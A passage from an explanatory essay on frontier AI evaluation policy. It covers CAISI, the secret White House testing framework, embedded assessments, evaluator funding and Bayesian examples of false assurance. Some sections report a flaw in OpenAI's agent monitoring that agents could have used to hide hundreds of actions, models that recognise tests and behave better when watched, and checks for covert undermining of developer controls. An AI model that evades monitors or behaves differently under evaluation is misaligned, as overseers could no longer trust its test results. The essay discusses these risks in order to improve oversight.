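By November, CAISI's position had weakened further. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story in La Nación, reports that the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two anonymous former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring it more influence and money.

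The centre has still published some material, so the claim that it "stopped publishing its research" is too broad. In October the centre and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST thinks these could reinforce public confidence. On 24 November the centre asked for comments on draft guidance about measuring "uplift", which is how much more someone can do with a model than without it (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)).

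CAISI still publishes methods, but it seems to have released no new report on a particular model between the end of July and early December. Better methods may help evaluators, but a reader can't learn from them whether the latest model is safe.

### The framework nobody outside may read

The June order also created a system for testing models, mostly in private. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how it works.

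1. A small group of national-security officials develops classified tests of models' cyber capabilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it.
3. The government asks the developers of those models for access, for up to 30 days before they first release them to "trusted partners".
4. The trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, get the models early so that they can prepare their defences. The order gives no public criteria for choosing them.

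The Federation's main objection is that the same official sets and applies the standard, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres depend on the government for money rather than on AI developers, so they would be better placed to catch technical errors than to resist political pressure.

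The White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the administration had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic. Other developers know less about the rules, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

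CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release results or say whether a company took part. The public knows OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra because its chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to tell Axios. He called the process "productive", which could mean the government found serious problems or found none.

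Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the group received 132 pages in September, almost entirely redacted. Weeks later, the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

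### Who decided on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6?

The June restrictions barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that OpenAI also limited access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration. Because these decisions had large and immediate effects, they are the best American test of whether evaluation results influence officials' actions.

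Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that CAISI's results had little influence. The Commerce Department formally made the decision about Anthropic's models, but Transformer describes a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Sacks, chief of staff Susie Wiles and treasury secretary Scott Bessent. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline. Chris Fall, CAISI's director at the time, was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities and later held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials.

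Politico named seven officials who took part in the early discussions, and none of them worked at CAISI. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. OpenAI's case is even less clear. The administration delayed GPT-5.6 and then approved it, but nobody has published what changed in between. OpenAI could have added a safeguard, a test could have found no problems, or someone could have persuaded the administration to approve the model.

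This account warrants caution. Transformer's article argues for a stronger CAISI, and it hedges its claim about the tests with "seem". It also notes that the developers' system cards for these models report several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI, but developers may leave some government findings, particularly classified ones, out of a public document.

No detailed official account appears to contradict Transformer. In June, a White House spokeswoman said only that numerous agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda and were working closely together, which could be true whether CAISI had a large role or almost none.

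Even if Transformer is right about CAISI, other evaluations may have influenced the government. The NSA could have run its own tests, or officials could have relied on results from Anthropic. Without the documents, outsiders can't tell whether the government acted on evidence from another source or on very little evidence.

Politics is a plausible alternative explanation for the June restrictions because the administration was already in conflict with Anthropic. Tom's Hardware reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic. These events don't prove that the restrictions were political, but they do mean that the government had more to gain than usual from showing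 its evidence.

On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked for an unclassified explanation, with a classified annex if necessary, and called for Congress to set the rules in law. They warned that "black-box" decisions could push customers towards Chinese models. A foreign bank that can lose access to an American model overnight without learning why has a practical reason to choose one that it can download and keep.

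### Can officials use secret results well?

Officials can make good decisions with results that the public never sees. Developers have fixed faults after private reports from government evaluators, and Gujarat's factories polluted less even though only they and the regulator received the audits. Keeping a result secret also has some advantages.

The clearest benefit of keeping evaluation results secret is that attackers don't learn about unfixed flaws. A government may also want to compare a model's abilities with its intelligence about particular enemies, which it can't do in public.

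Tests also lose their value if developers train models on them. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which sells evaluations to the government, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, and that evaluators should hold back questions to keep results trustworthy. He has a commercial interest in private tests, but school exams have the same problem. Developers could game a published threshold in a similar way.

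Semafor columnist Reed doubts that anybody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe, which would mean the science can't yet support a public safety verdict. He thinks the framework's real purpose is to give the government a head start on what is coming, which could help it defend networks and attack those of other countries.

This is a reasonable defence of secrecy about some results. But an agency that wants to use a model's hacking skills has less reason to restrict the model or help fix the weaknesses it exploits. The NSA also gathers foreign intelligence, so an outside check on its judgements would be useful, even if the reviewers needed security clearances.

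The arguments for keeping details secret do not justify keeping the whole process secret. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that the government should withhold information that could help an attacker, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the general criteria. CAISI's July reports support this position, since they gave scores, described the tests and stated the main limitations without publishing a usable attack.

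### Does the public have grounds for confidence?

A secret evaluation gives the public reasons for confidence only if people have reasons to trust the process. Suppose a voter thinks a model is 70% likely to be safe, then hears that the government has blocked it. If she knew that officials had based the decision only on the strong test, which 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones pass, her confidence that the model is safe should fall to about 21%.

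Now suppose that she knows nothing about the test and suspects that politics affects the outcome. She guesses that officials would block 60% of unsafe models and 40% of safe ones. Her confidence should fall only to

0.7 × 0.4 / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 61%.

Approval should also raise the voter's confidence less, to about 78%, compared with 95% if she knew the model had passed the strong test. These percentages are hypothetical, but they show that secrecy can waste good evidence. Even if officials used the strong test and followed its result exactly, she would have no way of knowing to react more strongly.

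Other regulators show that security and openness can coexist to some degree. The Associated Press story reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration shares the data from its car crash tests. The comparison is imperfect because crash data does not help anyone attack a car, but drivers can at least see what the agency tested.

Jake Taylor, who is credited with establishing CAISI and now runs an AI company, similarly argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that the US government should check powerful systems against safety benchmarks that are "public and interpretable". A workable compromise might be to publish the general criteria, the evaluator's name, the model version and a short verdict, while keeping the test questions and the most dangerous findings secret. Outsiders with security clearances could then check that the public verdict matched the secret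 evidence.

There is little direct evidence of how Americans have reacted to the secrecy. CBS reports that nearly two-thirds think government policy will probably not ensure that AI is used appropriately. This fits the critics' prediction that a hidden framework would not build trust, but people may have held this opinion before the framework existed, and many have probably never heard of it.

### The White House accord and the states

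On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The Associated Press reported that the accord covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it. By November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance.

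An external auditor could be an improvement, depending on who chooses and pays it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), published the day before the signing, objects that safety claims rest entirely on evaluations by developers or by assessors they select. The accord will leave that problem in place if each signatory can select its own auditor, the same arrangement under which Gujarat's audits were unreliable.

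State legislators have proposed stronger roles for third parties, but the details vary widely. The table shows the two California bills as their sponsors first proposed them in 2025.

| Measure | Who evaluates? | Who sees the findings? | What follows a bad finding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company and an external auditor | No public reporting system announced | No legal penalty |
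| New York's RAISE Act | The developer, with outside evaluators optional | The public sees the developer's safety framework and summaries, and the state receives incident reports | Fines for breaking the disclosure and reporting rules, rather than for a bad test result |
| California's SB 813 | Private bodies approved by the state attorney general | The certifying body, with general reports to the state | The developer can miss out on certification and the legal protection that comes with it |
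| California's AB 1405 | Auditors registered with the state | The company that the auditor examined | Nothing automatic, because the bill regulates auditors rather than models |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027, so there is no record yet of how it works in practice. It should make more information public, but a developer can comply without letting an outsider test its model. A company that published a worrying result and described it honestly might not break any rule.

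SB 813 would make a bad finding more damaging to a developer, because certification would help the developer defend itself in lawsuits over harm caused by its model. Developers would therefore have a reason to seek outside evaluation voluntarily, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. Much would depend on whether the attorney general was willing to withdraw approval from certifiers that were too lenient.

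AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct, and would restrict auditors' financial ties to the companies they examine. Those rules could make audits more believable, but another law would have to require the audits.

A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would move CAISI out of NIST and let it license private organisations to audit frontier models, according to Transformer. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The draft would authorise $100 million for CAISI, which had about $15 million this year, including part of a loan. The bill had not been introduced by July, and Transformer judged that a dispute over how far it would override state laws had left it almost no chance in this Congress.

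## How much confidence does a published result justify?

The American proposals would produce more reports by outside auditors. The confidence such a report justifies depends mainly on how often an unsafe model would get the same result as a safe one. In 2025 and 2026, evaluators often had only days to test a model, and developers controlled much of what evaluators could see and publish. A clean report from this period therefore justifies only a modest rise in confidence. A report that found problems usually deserves more weight because it came out despite those limits.

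### What a clean report shows

The minister's calculations all use Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a belief on new evidence. To find the chance that a model with a clean report is safe, the rule divides the chance that a model is safe and gets a clean report by the chance that any model, safe or not, gets one.

Suppose she again starts out 70% confident that a model is safe, and the evaluator's test gives a clean result for 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones. Among 1,000 models like this one, 700 would be safe and 630 of those would pass. Of the 300 unsafe models, 90 would pass. A clean report should therefore raise her confidence to

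630 / (630 + 90) = 87.5%.

The other 280 models would fail, including 70 safe ones, so an adverse report should lower her confidence to 25%.

These figures assume that the evaluator publishes whatever it finds. Suppose instead that it is pliable, and turns half of its bad results into clean reports to please the developer. Of the 280 models that failed, 140 now get clean reports, and 35 of those are safe. A clean report should then raise her confidence only to

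(630 + 35) / (720 + 140) ≈ 77%.

An adverse report from the pliable evaluator should still lower confidence in the model's safety to 25%, because the evaluator hides bad results at the same rate for safe and unsafe models. This kind of pressure makes favorable reports weaker evidence but does not weaken adverse ones.

If the minister doesn't know about the pressure, a clean report will still raise her confidence to 87.5%. The extra ten percentage points are false assurance, meaning unjustified confidence created by a report.

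### What silence shows

A developer might prefer to suppress a bad report. This doesn't help if everyone knows that the evaluator tests every model. A model without a report must then have failed, so the minister should put its chance of being safe at 25%, just as she would if she had read the bad report.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out a general version of this argument in 1981. Suppose four developers hold truthful test results that would justify 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% confidence in their models. If none of them publishes, readers can only assume the average, 60%, so the developer with the 90% result gains by publishing. The average for the other three then falls to 50%, so the developer with the 70% result publishes too. The average for the last two is 40%, so the developer with the 50% result also publishes. Only the developer with the 30% result stays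 silent, and readers can infer that its result is the worst. Economists call this process unravelling.

Unravelling works only if readers know that the developer has a result and draw the right conclusion when it says nothing. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, describe later research that found unravelling fragile. For example, voluntary disclosure can fail when some customers don't understand what companies disclose, and competition can weaken the incentive to disclose.

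With frontier models, readers often don't know whether anybody has done a test. Suppose the evaluator tests only half of the 1,000 models, chosen without regard to their safety. There will be 500 untested models, of which 350 are safe, and 140 models with suppressed bad reports, of which 35 are safe. A model with no report is then

(350 + 35) / (500 + 140) ≈ 60%

likely to be safe. If the evaluator tests only a fifth of the models, the figure is 67%, barely below the 70% the minister started with. A developer with a bad result can hide it among all the models that nobody tested.

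Announcing a test before it begins lets readers notice if no report follows and ask why. In November 2026, for example, the non-profit Transluce published *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which describes a six-week assessment due to start in December and the report that should follow.

### Better decisions or more trust?

Suppose the minister must decide whether a developer can release a model now or must wait until it has stronger safeguards. Delay means a loss of 10 in benefits. Releasing an unsafe model means a loss of 40, and releasing a safe one means no loss. Without a report, release has an expected loss of 12 (30% of 40), so she delays and loses 10.

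With an honest report, she can do better. There is a 72% chance of a clean report, after which she releases the model and runs a 12.5% risk of losing 40, an expected loss of 5. After an adverse report, she delays. Her overall expected loss is

0.72 × 5 + 0.28 × 10 = 6.4.

The table compares this with other evaluators.

| Evaluator | Confidence that a clean report justifies | Minister's expected loss |
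|---|---|---|
| None | No report | 10 |
| Honest | 87.5% | 6.4 |
| Turns half its bad results into clean reports | 77% | 9.2 |
| Turns all its bad results into clean reports, and she believes them | 70% | 12 |

A report's value is how much it improves decisions. Here, the honest evaluator's reports are worth 3.6 and the pliable evaluator's only 0.8.

The rise in trust would be a misleading measure of that value. With the honest evaluator, the minister's average confidence will stay at 70%. If she wrongly believes that the pliable evaluator is honest, it will rise to about 79%, even though that evaluator's results help her much less in making her decision.

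False assurance can also make a report worse than no report. If the evaluator hides more than about 64% of its bad results, the minister does worse by taking clean reports at face value than by always delaying.

A report that can't change a decision has no value by this measure. Given these costs, the minister should release a model whenever she is more than 75% confident that it is safe. If she started out 97% confident, even an adverse report would leave her at 82%, so she would release the model either way. A warning can still change a decision when nobody is required to act on it, since developers have fixed faults voluntarily. Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI capabilities* relays a stronger argument than this evidence supports, that even perfectly trustworthy warnings matter only if somebody has to act on them.

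### Who controls the findings?

Developers keep some details private to protect themselves from attackers and competitors, but readers may need those details to judge a model's risk.

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings without the company's editorial control. OpenAI endorsed editorial independence a few days later. But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication.

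Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports. Anthropic's right to approve reports is a particular problem for readers because new evaluators have no record of publishing bad news.

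In October, METR and Redwood Research described a three-week review of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the patches.

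METR's November report on Anthropic was more alarming. METR estimated that the company's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that the redactions included some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk.

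ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He accepted that the heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up.

McCandlish's reason is plausible, and Anthropic did let METR publish an unwelcome conclusion, which makes METR less likely to be as pliable as the invented evaluator. But readers still have to trust METR for much of the reasoning, and they can't tell whether a redaction protected a secret or Anthropic's reputation.

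### Embedded assessments

Evaluators who work inside a company can examine systems and records it would never send to an outsider, so they should miss fewer problems. In the first embedded assessment, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring agents and found several weaknesses the company had not known about.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends making such assessments continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Evaluators would get whatever access they asked for unless the developer gave a specific reason to refuse. The developer could redact sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would say whether the redactions mattered to its conclusions. Onsite inspection is already common in nuclear power, banking and meat production, but inspectors in those industries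 usually have a legal right to enter.

By late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both begun to apply the idea. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. The table lists their tasks and some of the limits that were public by the end of November.

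| Organisation | What it will examine at OpenAI | Some limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some public findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and its monitoring of models | The first phase of the misbehaviour assessment covers one run |
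| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |

Several researchers thought these arrangements fell short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman had promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who said that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise". His role meant he knew the subject well, but OpenAI had recently fired him, so he also had reason to be critical.

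Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access and must approve the staff Transluce sends. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an unusual rule that lets Apollo publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

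OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors could ask to speak to employees it had not approved in advance. OpenAI said in a blog post, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, that the access would help assessors uncover failures that it "may not have anticipated". Assessors are less likely to find such failures if they mostly see what OpenAI has already thought to show them.

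The agreements do protect readers by letting evaluators disclose limits on their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain its working conditions publicly as an essential part of the pilot. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI declined, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Readers who know what an evaluator could not examine can at least give a clean report less weight.

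Readers will find it harder to allow for the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. If Transluce finds its most worrying result in an unreleased model, the safety committee will learn of it but the public won't. Readers could then see a clean report on the released models and wrongly assume it covered everything Transluce had tested.

### Who pays the evaluator?

An evaluator that depends on a developer for money may worry about losing that money if its report is unfavorable. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its embedded evaluation, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to companies under a separate business relationship, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test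 if an AI model is safe*.

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. They wrote that an evaluator should have no other significant business with frontier AI companies and that no payment should depend on its findings. Accenture seems to fail the condition on other business. A harsh report could lose it that business as well as its evaluation fee, though this doesn't show that its evaluators will be dishonest.

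A less obvious tie is that investors in a small evaluation company could reasonably hope one of the companies it evaluates will buy it. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

METR avoids most of these problems by taking no payment from AI companies. But it has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that people working on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and employees.

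Personal ties are hard to avoid in such a small field. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British firm that assesses safety-critical systems, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies. A commenter on the forum post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* made a similar point about financial regulators, and argued that critics should look for bad decisions rather than infer them from personal ties. The commenter took evaluators' fear of losing access to models more seriously. That seems right, because an evaluator who loses access cannot write a report at all, whereas a friendship might not influence the report.

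Independent funding is the usual remedy. Anthropic says that in the long term the money "should come from pooled or government sources", though its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no settled system exists. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, with waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. They suggest an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the American board that oversees the accountants of public companies.

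A funding pool would reduce the pressure on evaluators but not remove it. Gujarat's reform combined pooled funding with random assignment of auditors and checks on their work. METR has its own funding but still worried about discouraging developers from inviting outside evaluators. Public funding brings a different risk, because officials can restrict what an evaluator publishes. They told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

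### Four days with a model

Evaluators often have to rush. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release. NPR reports that SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and then got only four days. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) notes that AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which also evaluates models, told NPR that outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice and that he expected the problem to get worse.

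Suppose an evaluator makes 75 careful attempts a day to get a model to misbehave, and every attempt fails. After four days (300 attempts), the true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. After 20 days (1,500 attempts), that upper limit falls to about 0.2%. Over a million similar requests, the model could misbehave up to about 10,000 times at the first limit and 2,000 times at the second.

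A longer test would also give the evaluator time to fix mistakes and try new methods. Charnock and colleagues argue that more time and access would reduce both missed dangers and false alarms, and they propose three levels of access.

1. At the lowest level, evaluators can only put questions to the model and read its answers, with little information about how it works.
2. At the middle level, they get limited access to its internal workings and substantial information from the developer.
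3. At the highest level, they can inspect its internal workings fully and retrain it, with comprehensive information.

The lowest level might be enough for a minor update, and the highest would suit a large jump in capability. A finding of no danger is more informative when evaluators have deeper access. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, an older forum post, explains that if evaluators have more access than users will and still can't find a danger, users are less likely to find one.

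Giving evaluators more access would take up developers' staff time, and giving them more time to test could delay a release. An evaluator with full access could also leak valuable secrets. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with safeguards used in other industries, but few developers will volunteer for a long delay while their competitors keep releasing models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies can "almost dictate terms" and that changing this would take a law.

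### Reporting standards

A standard format can help readers notice weaknesses, such as SecureBio having only four days for its evaluation. We know about the four days because SecureBio follows AEF-1, a voluntary standard under which evaluators disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, so readers can see that SecureBio had a fifth of that time.

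STREAM, a standard that researchers proposed in 2025, sets out what a developer's report should disclose about tests of chemical and biological capabilities, including how the developer ran the tests and interpreted the results. A reader with this information is less likely to mistake a test that barely challenged the model for a demanding one.

Reporting standards can help readers judge a weak test, but they don't make the test stronger. SecureBio, for example, had only four days and disclosed that this was too little time. Evaluators can also follow a format without giving useful answers, and readers without technical training may not know which disclosures matter. The standards work best when someone who can act on them, such as a regulator or a large customer, refuses to rely on reports that don't meet them.

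### Models that recognise tests

Some models can tell a test from ordinary use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave better when they think somebody is testing them. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a model capable of both deception and evaluation awareness could appear harmless in tests but behave differently in real use. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where models believe nobody is watching.

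Evaluation awareness can do as much damage as a dishonest evaluator. In the first example, 210 of the 300 unsafe models failed an honest test. If half of those recognised the test and behaved well, 105 more unsafe models would pass, and a clean report would justify only

630 / (630 + 90 + 105) ≈ 76%.

That is slightly worse than the pliable evaluator's 77%, although this evaluator did nothing wrong. It could have warned readers only if it had noticed that the models were behaving well just for the test.

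Evaluators can look for signs of evaluation awareness in a model's written reasoning. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* warns that competition may lead developers to build models whose reasoning people can't read, and that outside evaluators lack the time and access to test rigorously for evaluation awareness. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to be able to examine a model's internal workings. That could reveal awareness that doesn't appear in the written reasoning, but finding and interpreting the signs remains a research problem.

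Evaluators could also rely less on staged tests. Apollo plans to check whether models used inside OpenAI have tried to undermine their developers' controls during everyday work. A model is less likely to mistake real work for a test, though it might still behave better if it knew that the company kept records.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks to serve long-term goals beyond the task itself. Evaluation awareness is a reason to give less weight to good behaviour in an obvious test than to good behaviour in real work, but the evidence Mallen describes still has some value.

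### From the test to ordinary use

Even if a model behaves naturally in a test, its users may give it tasks that the test didn't cover. Mallen said it was "very difficult" to make sure that results are informative beyond the settings of a test. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that short-term tests and fixed sets of questions reveal little about how AI systems perform in the real world.

The problem is worse for agents, which work for longer and encounter more unexpected situations than chatbots. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), written after a workshop at the Brookings Institution and Carnegie Mellon University, concludes that many existing methods are poorly suited to systems that act on their own over time. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step from testing a model to testing a group of agents adds reasons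 for results to vary.

Results can also go out of date within days if the developer adjusts the model or its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues propose attaching conditions to each finding, so that it lapses automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. They would combine occasional deep audits, new reviews after major releases or incidents, and automatic monitoring in between. Developers would have to give auditors near-permanent access so that they could see changes as they happen.

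### Assurance levels

Audits vary widely in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much an auditor could establish. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation. An auditor at the top level could rule out any significant deception by the company.

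They recommend the first level, roughly the best of current practice, for frontier AI in general, and say the companies closest to the frontier should reach the second soon. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, so no auditor can currently rule out serious deception. Even a good audit from 2026 therefore does not prove that the developer was honest.

The levels could themselves create false assurance. They describe only how thorough an audit was, but customers could easily assume that a model with a "level two" audit is safer than one with a "level one" audit. The minister also cannot work out from a level how many unsafe models would pass, which she needs to know to apply Bayes' rule.

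Auditors also need definite commitments to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that 12 developers' safety policies scored between 8% and 34%, with a median of 18%, against criteria drawn from other high-risk industries. None scored above 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. Many policies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. If an auditor confirmed that a company had kept a promise worded this way, the public would learn almost nothing about its models.

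A developer that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so policies could become much clearer without anyone inventing new practices. But precise promises give auditors more opportunities to find that a company has broken them.

### What if only some users understand?

Even accurate certification can fail if too few people understand it. Zhang and colleagues analyse this with a mathematical model of two competing AI companies. Each company chooses whether to offer a more reliable AI, which is slower and costs more to develop and supply. The company can buy truthful certification, but only some users understand what the certificate means. The others judge mostly by price and speed.

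In the model, the average user values the more reliable AI at

λ*v* − *ℓ*,

where *v* is the real benefit of its reliability, *ℓ* is the cost of its slowness, and λ is the share of users who understand the certificate.

Suppose the better AI's reliability is worth 10 to each user, its slowness reduces its value to each user by 2, and supplying it costs the company an extra 2 per user. Each person who switched to it would create a net benefit of 6. But if only 30% of users understand the certificate, the average user sees an advantage of 1 (0.3 × 10 − 2), which is less than the extra cost of supply.

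If we assume moderate customer loyalty, we can use these invented numbers in the formulas to calculate what happens to a company that offers the better AI while its competitor doesn't.

| Users who understand the certificate | Market share | Profit per user in the market, before development and certification costs |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 46% | 1.7 |
| All | 75% | 4.5 |

If both companies offered the less reliable AI, each would earn 2. So at 30%, neither company has a reason to improve, even if the better AI cost nothing to develop. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap when society would be better off with one reliable provider.

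In the quality trap, a good company tells the truth but gains too little from it. Under the unravelling argument, by contrast, companies disclose good results because readers understand them and suspect the worst of any company that stays silent.

Zhang and colleagues' paper has not been peer-reviewed, and its model leaves out repeated competition and company reputations. Large customers and insurers can also hire experts to read an evaluation, so the market may reward safety more than it would if only the public were buying. Still, better testing alone wouldn't solve the problem that Zhang and colleagues identify.

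The paper compares three policies. Standard certificates would help more users recognise a reliable AI. Minimum quality standards would work even if users understood nothing, but they could ban cheap products that are good enough for low-stakes tasks. Making companies liable for errors would raise the cost of selling an unreliable AI without requiring users to read anything.

The quality trap would probably be worse for the most severe risks from frontier models, because users have much less reason to pay for safeguards that mainly protect other people, however well they understand the evaluator's report.
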